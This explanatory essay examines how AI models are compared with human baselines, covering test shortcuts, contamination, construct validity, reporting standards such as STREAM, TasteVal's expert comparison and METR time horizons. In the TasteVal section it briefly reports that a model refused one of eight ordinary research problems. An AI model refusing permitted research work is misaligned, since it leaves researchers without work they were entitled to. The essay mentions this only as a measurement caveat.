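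But the models don't depend on these shortcuts to judge what follows from a text. With the sentences intact, every model got at least 93% of the clue-free items right. The new items were fairly easy, and most were checked by only one volunteer each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, BERT's failure on HANS is a poor guide to what these models can do.

A model can also answer a reading question from what it already knows, as a doctor might. BioASQ has yes/no questions about biomedical research, each with passages containing the evidence. Without the passages, models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, most likely because they already knew the answers. In that case, the score reflects medical knowledge more than the ability to read a research paper.

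### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test items appear in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of solving the problem. This matters most for public tests with fixed answers, such as old mathematics exams.

To estimate the effect of training on test problems, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, an American school mathematics competition with 30 new problems a year. The 2024 problems had been online long enough for many models to train on them. Lower scores in 2025 could also mean that the exam was harder, so the paper checked how human contestants' scores had changed.

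Suppose a contestant needed 50% to reach the top tenth in 2025 and 55% in 2024. A model with 50% in 2025 should have scored about 55% on the 2024 exam. If it scored 70%, contamination could explain the extra 15 points. By this method, many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and one exceeded its expected score by much more. The method assumes that the change in difficulty was the same for people and models, which is hard to check with only 30 problems a year.

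A model with an inflated score may still beat people on new problems. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-5 scored 95.0, compared with 84.4 for the top 1% of human contestants. But GPT-5 came out months after the exam, so its training data could have included the problems. The gold-medal score of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is stronger evidence, because the problems were new.

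Finding a test's text in the training data doesn't prove that it raised the score either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public text collection closely related to the training data of two of their models, and found the premises of 21% of MNLI items and 72% of items in ANLI's first round. If memory had helped the models cope with missing words, they should have done better on these items. But only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about 4. Many of the premises come from public sources such as Wikipedia, and a model that has read one hasn't necessarily seen the question or the answer. The search could find only exact copies, so it may have missed reworded ones.

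### The case against dismissing the models

People take shortcuts too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some then said that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence means only that the violin gathered dust while he played. Crowdworkers got about a quarter of the HANS items wrong, even after the researchers excluded 105 others who failed simple control questions.

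Low scores can be as misleading as high ones. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should account for this distinction. As Ying and colleagues summarise his reasoning, people and machines may take a test under different conditions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. It objects that language model researchers almost always use the distinction to discount good results and hardly ever to excuse bad ones.

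BERT's score of zero on swapped subjects and objects is misleading. Earlier work had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, but the model hadn't learned from MNLI to use that distinction.

Unequal preparation can have a similar effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits Lampinen (2024) with the observation that people may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models have to answer without any examples. This can make a large difference. Madaan and colleagues found that their six models did poorly on four out of five tests when given no examples, and significantly better after just one. One example can hardly have taught a model what follows from what, so it probably showed the model how to answer. (On GLUE, the imbalance went the other way, since fine-tuned models trained on far more examples than people saw.)

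Some models also favour one answer when they are unsure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items when the nouns were missing. By raw score, it kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing, but this rose to 49% after Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its general preference for some answers over others.

Human baselines also measure performance. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving the visual puzzles in the ARC test, describes its average as what a paid internet worker will typically do "at the given pay rate". Higher pay for correct answers might have raised that average. A model that beats it has done better than people did under those conditions, which may be well below what they could do.

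These are good reasons to treat people and models alike, but a shortcut is still harmful if it fails in the situations where someone will rely on the model. BERT's errors on reversed subjects and objects would have been a serious problem for a lawyer who used it to check what a contract implied, however many mistakes crowdworkers made on the same test.

### Do nineteen tests measure nineteen abilities?

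Researchers can also compare scores across many tests to check a test's construct validity, which is whether its scores reflect the ability it is meant to measure. Two mathematics tests should rank models in much the same order, and should agree with each other more than either agrees with a geography test. If every test gives the same ranking, the scores provide little evidence that the tests measure different abilities.

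*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, examined 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between the model rankings on two tasks was 0.64. Individual pairs ranged from 0.11, for a task about sports and one about working out who is lying, to 0.93, for two tasks that involve looking things up in lists. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, and allowing for size reduced the average correlation to 0.48.

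The usual way to find hidden abilities in such data is factor analysis. It treats the scores **x** as

**x** = **Lf** + **e**

where **f** contains a few hidden abilities, **L** shows how much each task depends on each ability, and **e** is error. Kearns made two changes:

- Each ability depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).
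- A task score follows an S-shaped curve, *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e<sup>−α(*a* − β)</sup>). Here *a* is the combined ability that the task draws on, *c* is the score from guessing, β is the task's difficulty and α sets how steeply the score rises.

In the standard version, one dominant ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. An earlier study had found a similar factor and called it "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size. In the new model, three abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is strongest in simple tasks such as counting objects, and the third in tasks that require keeping track of several changes. The second links the Causal judgement task with tasks about sarcasm and humorous names, so a high score on Causal judgement may depend a good deal on a general feel for language.

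It is less clear that accounting for size made the difference. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size improved two standard measures that balance a model's fit against its complexity, but the version without size fitted the data slightly better.

If the three abilities are real, they should help predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. Kearns left out each task in turn and used the abilities to predict how the top fifth of models would score on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task, Temporal sequences. Without that task, the error was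 0.89, compared with 0.99 for the existing method.

Kearns's sample may also be less informative than its size suggests, because it includes every model with complete results. The earlier study used the same leaderboard but cut 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates.

The data include no people, and people's scores on the same tasks might group differently. If so, a person and a model could get the same score on Causal judgement for different reasons, and only the person's score might predict how well they would judge the cause of an accident.

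## How should a comparison with people be run and reported?

People and the model should answer the same items under conditions that fit the claim, and the report should give enough detail for others to check the result. Few published comparisons meet both requirements.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. They drew on measurement theory, the study of how to turn answers into meaningful scores, to recommend how to design, collect and report a baseline. They used a checklist of these recommendations for the review, and other researchers can use it to plan their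 own studies.

A checklist helps most before the study begins, because mistakes in the design are the hardest to repair. SuperGLUE's organisers could still fill a gap in the reporting by publishing DeBERTa's score on the 100 BoolQ items that people answered. But they would have to run the study again to increase the number of WiC annotators from four to forty.

Reviewers can judge only what researchers wrote down. Poor documentation prevents readers from checking whether a human score is right, but it doesn't prove that the score is wrong. A study that doesn't mention pay, for example, may still have paid people well.

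### Training and paying people

Declerck and colleagues want researchers to train people properly and pay them more, to match the effort developers put into improving their models. They suspect low pay reduced some human scores, such as those on ReCoRD, where crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour for checking items.

There is little evidence that pay affects people's scores. People scored 91.5 on ReCoRD but only 89.0 on BoolQ, even though the BoolQ crowdworkers earned $23.75 an hour and their answers were combined by majority vote. The two tasks are too different for this to show that pay doesn't matter. A proper test would offer two groups different rates for the same items.

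More training doesn't always make the comparison fairer, because people who studied thousands of labelled examples from QQP would pick up the unwritten rules behind its labels, just as BERT did. Researchers could test people before and after training to measure both how well they learn from a short explanation and how well trained staff would do.

Declerck and colleagues also suggest asking people to explain their answers, which should make them pay more attention and help researchers find ambiguous items. They want models to explain their answers too, but acknowledge that a model can give a right answer with a wrong explanation.

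### Publishing each person's answers

Declerck and colleagues ask researchers to publish three kinds of information about a human baseline:

- Who the annotators were, including their number, background, languages, expertise and pay, and how the researchers recruited them.
- How they worked, including their training and instructions, the number of people per item, and the rule that turned their answers into a score.
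- What each person answered.

The individual answers are the most useful of these because other researchers can use them to recalculate the human score. On WiC, they could replace the average of four people with a majority vote on any items that several people answered. On MultiRC, they could check whether the low exact-match score of 51.9 came from a few faulty questions or from one careless annotator. They could also report the gap between the best and worst annotators' scores.

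Publishing people's answers could spoil a test whose key is private. Their majority answers matched the key on every COPA item in their sample, so publishing them would reveal the key for those items. Researchers could instead publish whether each answer was right or wrong. For a task with two possible answers, that is enough to recalculate a majority vote without revealing which answer is correct.

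### Reporting tests of dangerous abilities

A human baseline matters more when a company uses it to judge whether a model is safe to release. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations.

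If a company compares its model with people, STREAM requires its report to:

- describe the people and how the researchers recruited them
- give statistics on their performance and explain how their test differed from the model's
- describe how the researchers elicited that performance, including the test conditions

A company that has no human baseline must explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

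All this information has to be in the company's own report. A human score that appears only in the paper that introduced the test doesn't count. This rule would prevent gaps like the missing human score for SWE-bench Verified beside Stanford HAI's chart.

For full credit, a report must also state which scores would suggest that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the researchers chose those thresholds before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which science undergraduates score 60% on multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems. A model that scores lower than the undergraduates almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, but one that scores higher needs further testing to show whether it has that skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping with real laboratory work.

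The human baseline in this example is much more useful for ruling out an ability than for confirming it. Even a low score is convincing only if the researchers gave the model a fair chance to do well, so STREAM also requires them to describe how they prompted the model.

STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a weak baseline, such as one from three unmotivated students. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that they still departed noticeably from its criteria. It suggested that developers could easily improve their reports by copying one another's best practices.

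### A profile instead of an average

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single average with a profile of ten mental abilities. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Eight are basic abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

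The method has three steps:

1. Test the AI system on several private tasks for each ability, with an independent party checking the tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, with the same instructions, examples and tools.
3. For each ability, report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms.

The sample is narrower than the whole world's population, which Romero and colleagues use for their scale, but researchers could actually recruit it.

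A profile can show weaknesses that an average hides. Suppose one system outperforms 70% of people on each of ten abilities, while another outperforms 94% on seven of them but only 14% on the other three, which include memory and planning. Both average 70%, but the second would be a poor choice for managing a long project.

The percentage of people a system matches or beats also gives more information about individuals than a mean or a majority vote does, but it is easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten abilities can match at least half of the sample. This is true for each ability separately, but many people could still beat the system on at least one. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be below the median on all ten (0.5¹⁰). Real abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be higher, though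 probably well below half.

The 99th percentile is a much stronger standard. If a system reached it on all ten abilities, at most 1% of people could beat it on any given ability, so at most 10% could beat it on at least one.

The main drawback of a profile of separate scores is that it often has no overall winner. If one system is better at reasoning and another at social cognition, a buyer has to decide which matters more, and a journalist can't fit ten percentages in a headline, so someone will probably average the scores again.

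If ten estimates each have a 95% confidence interval and their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one interval misses the true value. The sample of people also has to be large. With 100 people, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the estimate of the 99th percentile depends on a single person.

Each ability score still combines several tasks, so a system could score high on perception and still be unable to read clocks. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical systems, and say that attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests.

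### Comparing a model with the best of several experts

Most adults couldn't provide a useful baseline for AI research. For *TasteVal*, which tests how well models plan experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

TasteVal has eight research problems, such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful prompts. The person or model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate AI coding agent runs it and reports the results. The person or model then plans the next experiment. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of computing on one chip or 120 hours have passed.

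The conditions were unusually well matched. Experts and models had the same budgets and the same coding agent, which was not told whether it was working for a person or a model. Jaffe and Sherburn paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the subject beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing the experts and the model needed to reach the same score:

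compute multiplier = computing used by the expert baseline / computing used by the model

The comparison uses the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert finished after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 uses computing time more efficiently than a typical expert on problems like these. The comparison favours people in one respect, because it sets the best human attempt against the average of the model's runs, usually six per problem. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

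The result is much weaker evidence about the best experts in the field. If each expert attempted one problem, each problem had three experts on average. With normally distributed results, the best of three people is typically about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of ten is about 1.5 above it. Recruiting more experts would therefore have raised the baseline. The published interval accounts for variation in the choice of problems and model runs, but not in the choice of experts.

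The average multiplier also hides differences between problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn say are often orders of magnitude. A model that was ten times as efficient as the experts on four problems and about half as efficient on the other four would also average 2.3.

Another weakness is that TasteVal gives the tester a reliable score after each experiment, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts never tried this harder version and might have been less efficient on it too.

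In the transcripts, the strongest experts first checked how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation. The multiplier doesn't measure this difference.

### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses human working time as a scale instead of setting a human score to beat. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. In the usual calculation, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

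1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and β is 1, the model completes 92% of one-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, while Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. Later that year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that models' abilities in areas relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. These results are evidence of rapid progress on long tasks whose answers researchers can check. But a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model does better than a person who has 12 hours, because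 the model succeeds only about half the time on tasks of that length, and the person might succeed more often.

The scale depends on the human times, which are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler explains that METR's original analysis averages only the successful human attempts. If one person finishes a task in ten hours and two others fail, it counts as a ten-hour task. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so in this respect the original method underestimates models.

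People also work at very different speeds. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the human times by the same number doesn't affect the rate of growth. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

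Comparisons with people are hardest on long tasks. Cotra notes that METR, where she works, had to guess how long people would take more often for long tasks than for shorter ones. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress in ability may speed up or slow down even while time horizons double at a steady rate.

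A horizon is also weak evidence about work that is hard to score. METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reporting these results beside the horizon is more informative than combining them with it.

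### Are good baselines worth the cost?

Good human baselines are slow and expensive to collect. An expert's attempt at a TasteVal problem cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for a run by Opus 5.5. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the baseline cost about $219,000. But Jaffe and Sherburn used it to assess 20 models and can reuse it for new ones.

Baselines for ordinary language tests are much cheaper. If crowdworkers need a minute for each BoolQ item and earn $23.75 an hour, five answers to each of 100 items would cost about $200 in wages, and five answers to each of 1,000 items about $2,000. The larger sample would reduce the standard error of the human score from about 3 points to 1, which seems worth the extra money because developers will quote the score for years.

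To detect a half-point difference reliably, SuperGLUE would need more than ten times as many human-answered items as it had. The whole CB test has only 250 items, of which people answered 100, so the organisers would have to write more questions as well as pay more people.

The shortage of experts is a more serious objection. For some of METR's tasks, everyone who tried failed, so the human times are estimates. If only a few people can do a task, researchers may not be able to recruit even two of them. They can then follow STREAM's advice and use a different comparison. One option is an earlier model, and Jaffe and Sherburn already use GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as extra reference points.

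If the standards are too demanding, researchers may stop collecting human scores, which would leave readers worse off. A small baseline can still be useful if its description is clear. The scores of Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers gave a good idea of how much models could still improve on GLUE. Problems arose when developers used the same scores to claim that models had beaten people. A developer who can't afford a stronger baseline can publish the model's score and make a weaker claim.

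### The DeBERTa headline, rewritten

Microsoft could have used the headline "DeBERTa and people too close to call on SuperGLUE; model ahead on three of eight tasks". A short report under it could read:

> A group of Microsoft's DeBERTa models averaged 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight English-language tasks, compared with a published human estimate of 89.8. The half-point lead has a 95% margin of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 points either way, so it doesn't show that the model is better or worse than people overall. DeBERTa scored higher on BoolQ, MultiRC and ReCoRD, which all involve answering questions about a passage, while people scored higher on CB, COPA, RTE, WiC and WSC. Without MultiRC, people would lead by 93.1 to 92.3. The human average combines different groups, none of which took the whole suite. On five tasks, it uses the majority vote of five crowdworkers per item. On MultiRC, it combines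 the answers of four native English speakers. The WiC score is the average of four people working separately, and the ReCoRD score comes from crowdworkers who each answered alone. On BoolQ, CB and COPA, people answered 100 items per task, while DeBERTa answered the full tests. DeBERTa also trained on examples of the tasks, from a few hundred for COPA to about 101,000 for ReCoRD, while the crowdworkers on the majority-vote tasks practised on no more than 30 per task. Some details of the human baseline are missing, including the pay of the MultiRC and WiC annotators, the number of MultiRC questions that people answered, and each MultiRC annotator's own score.
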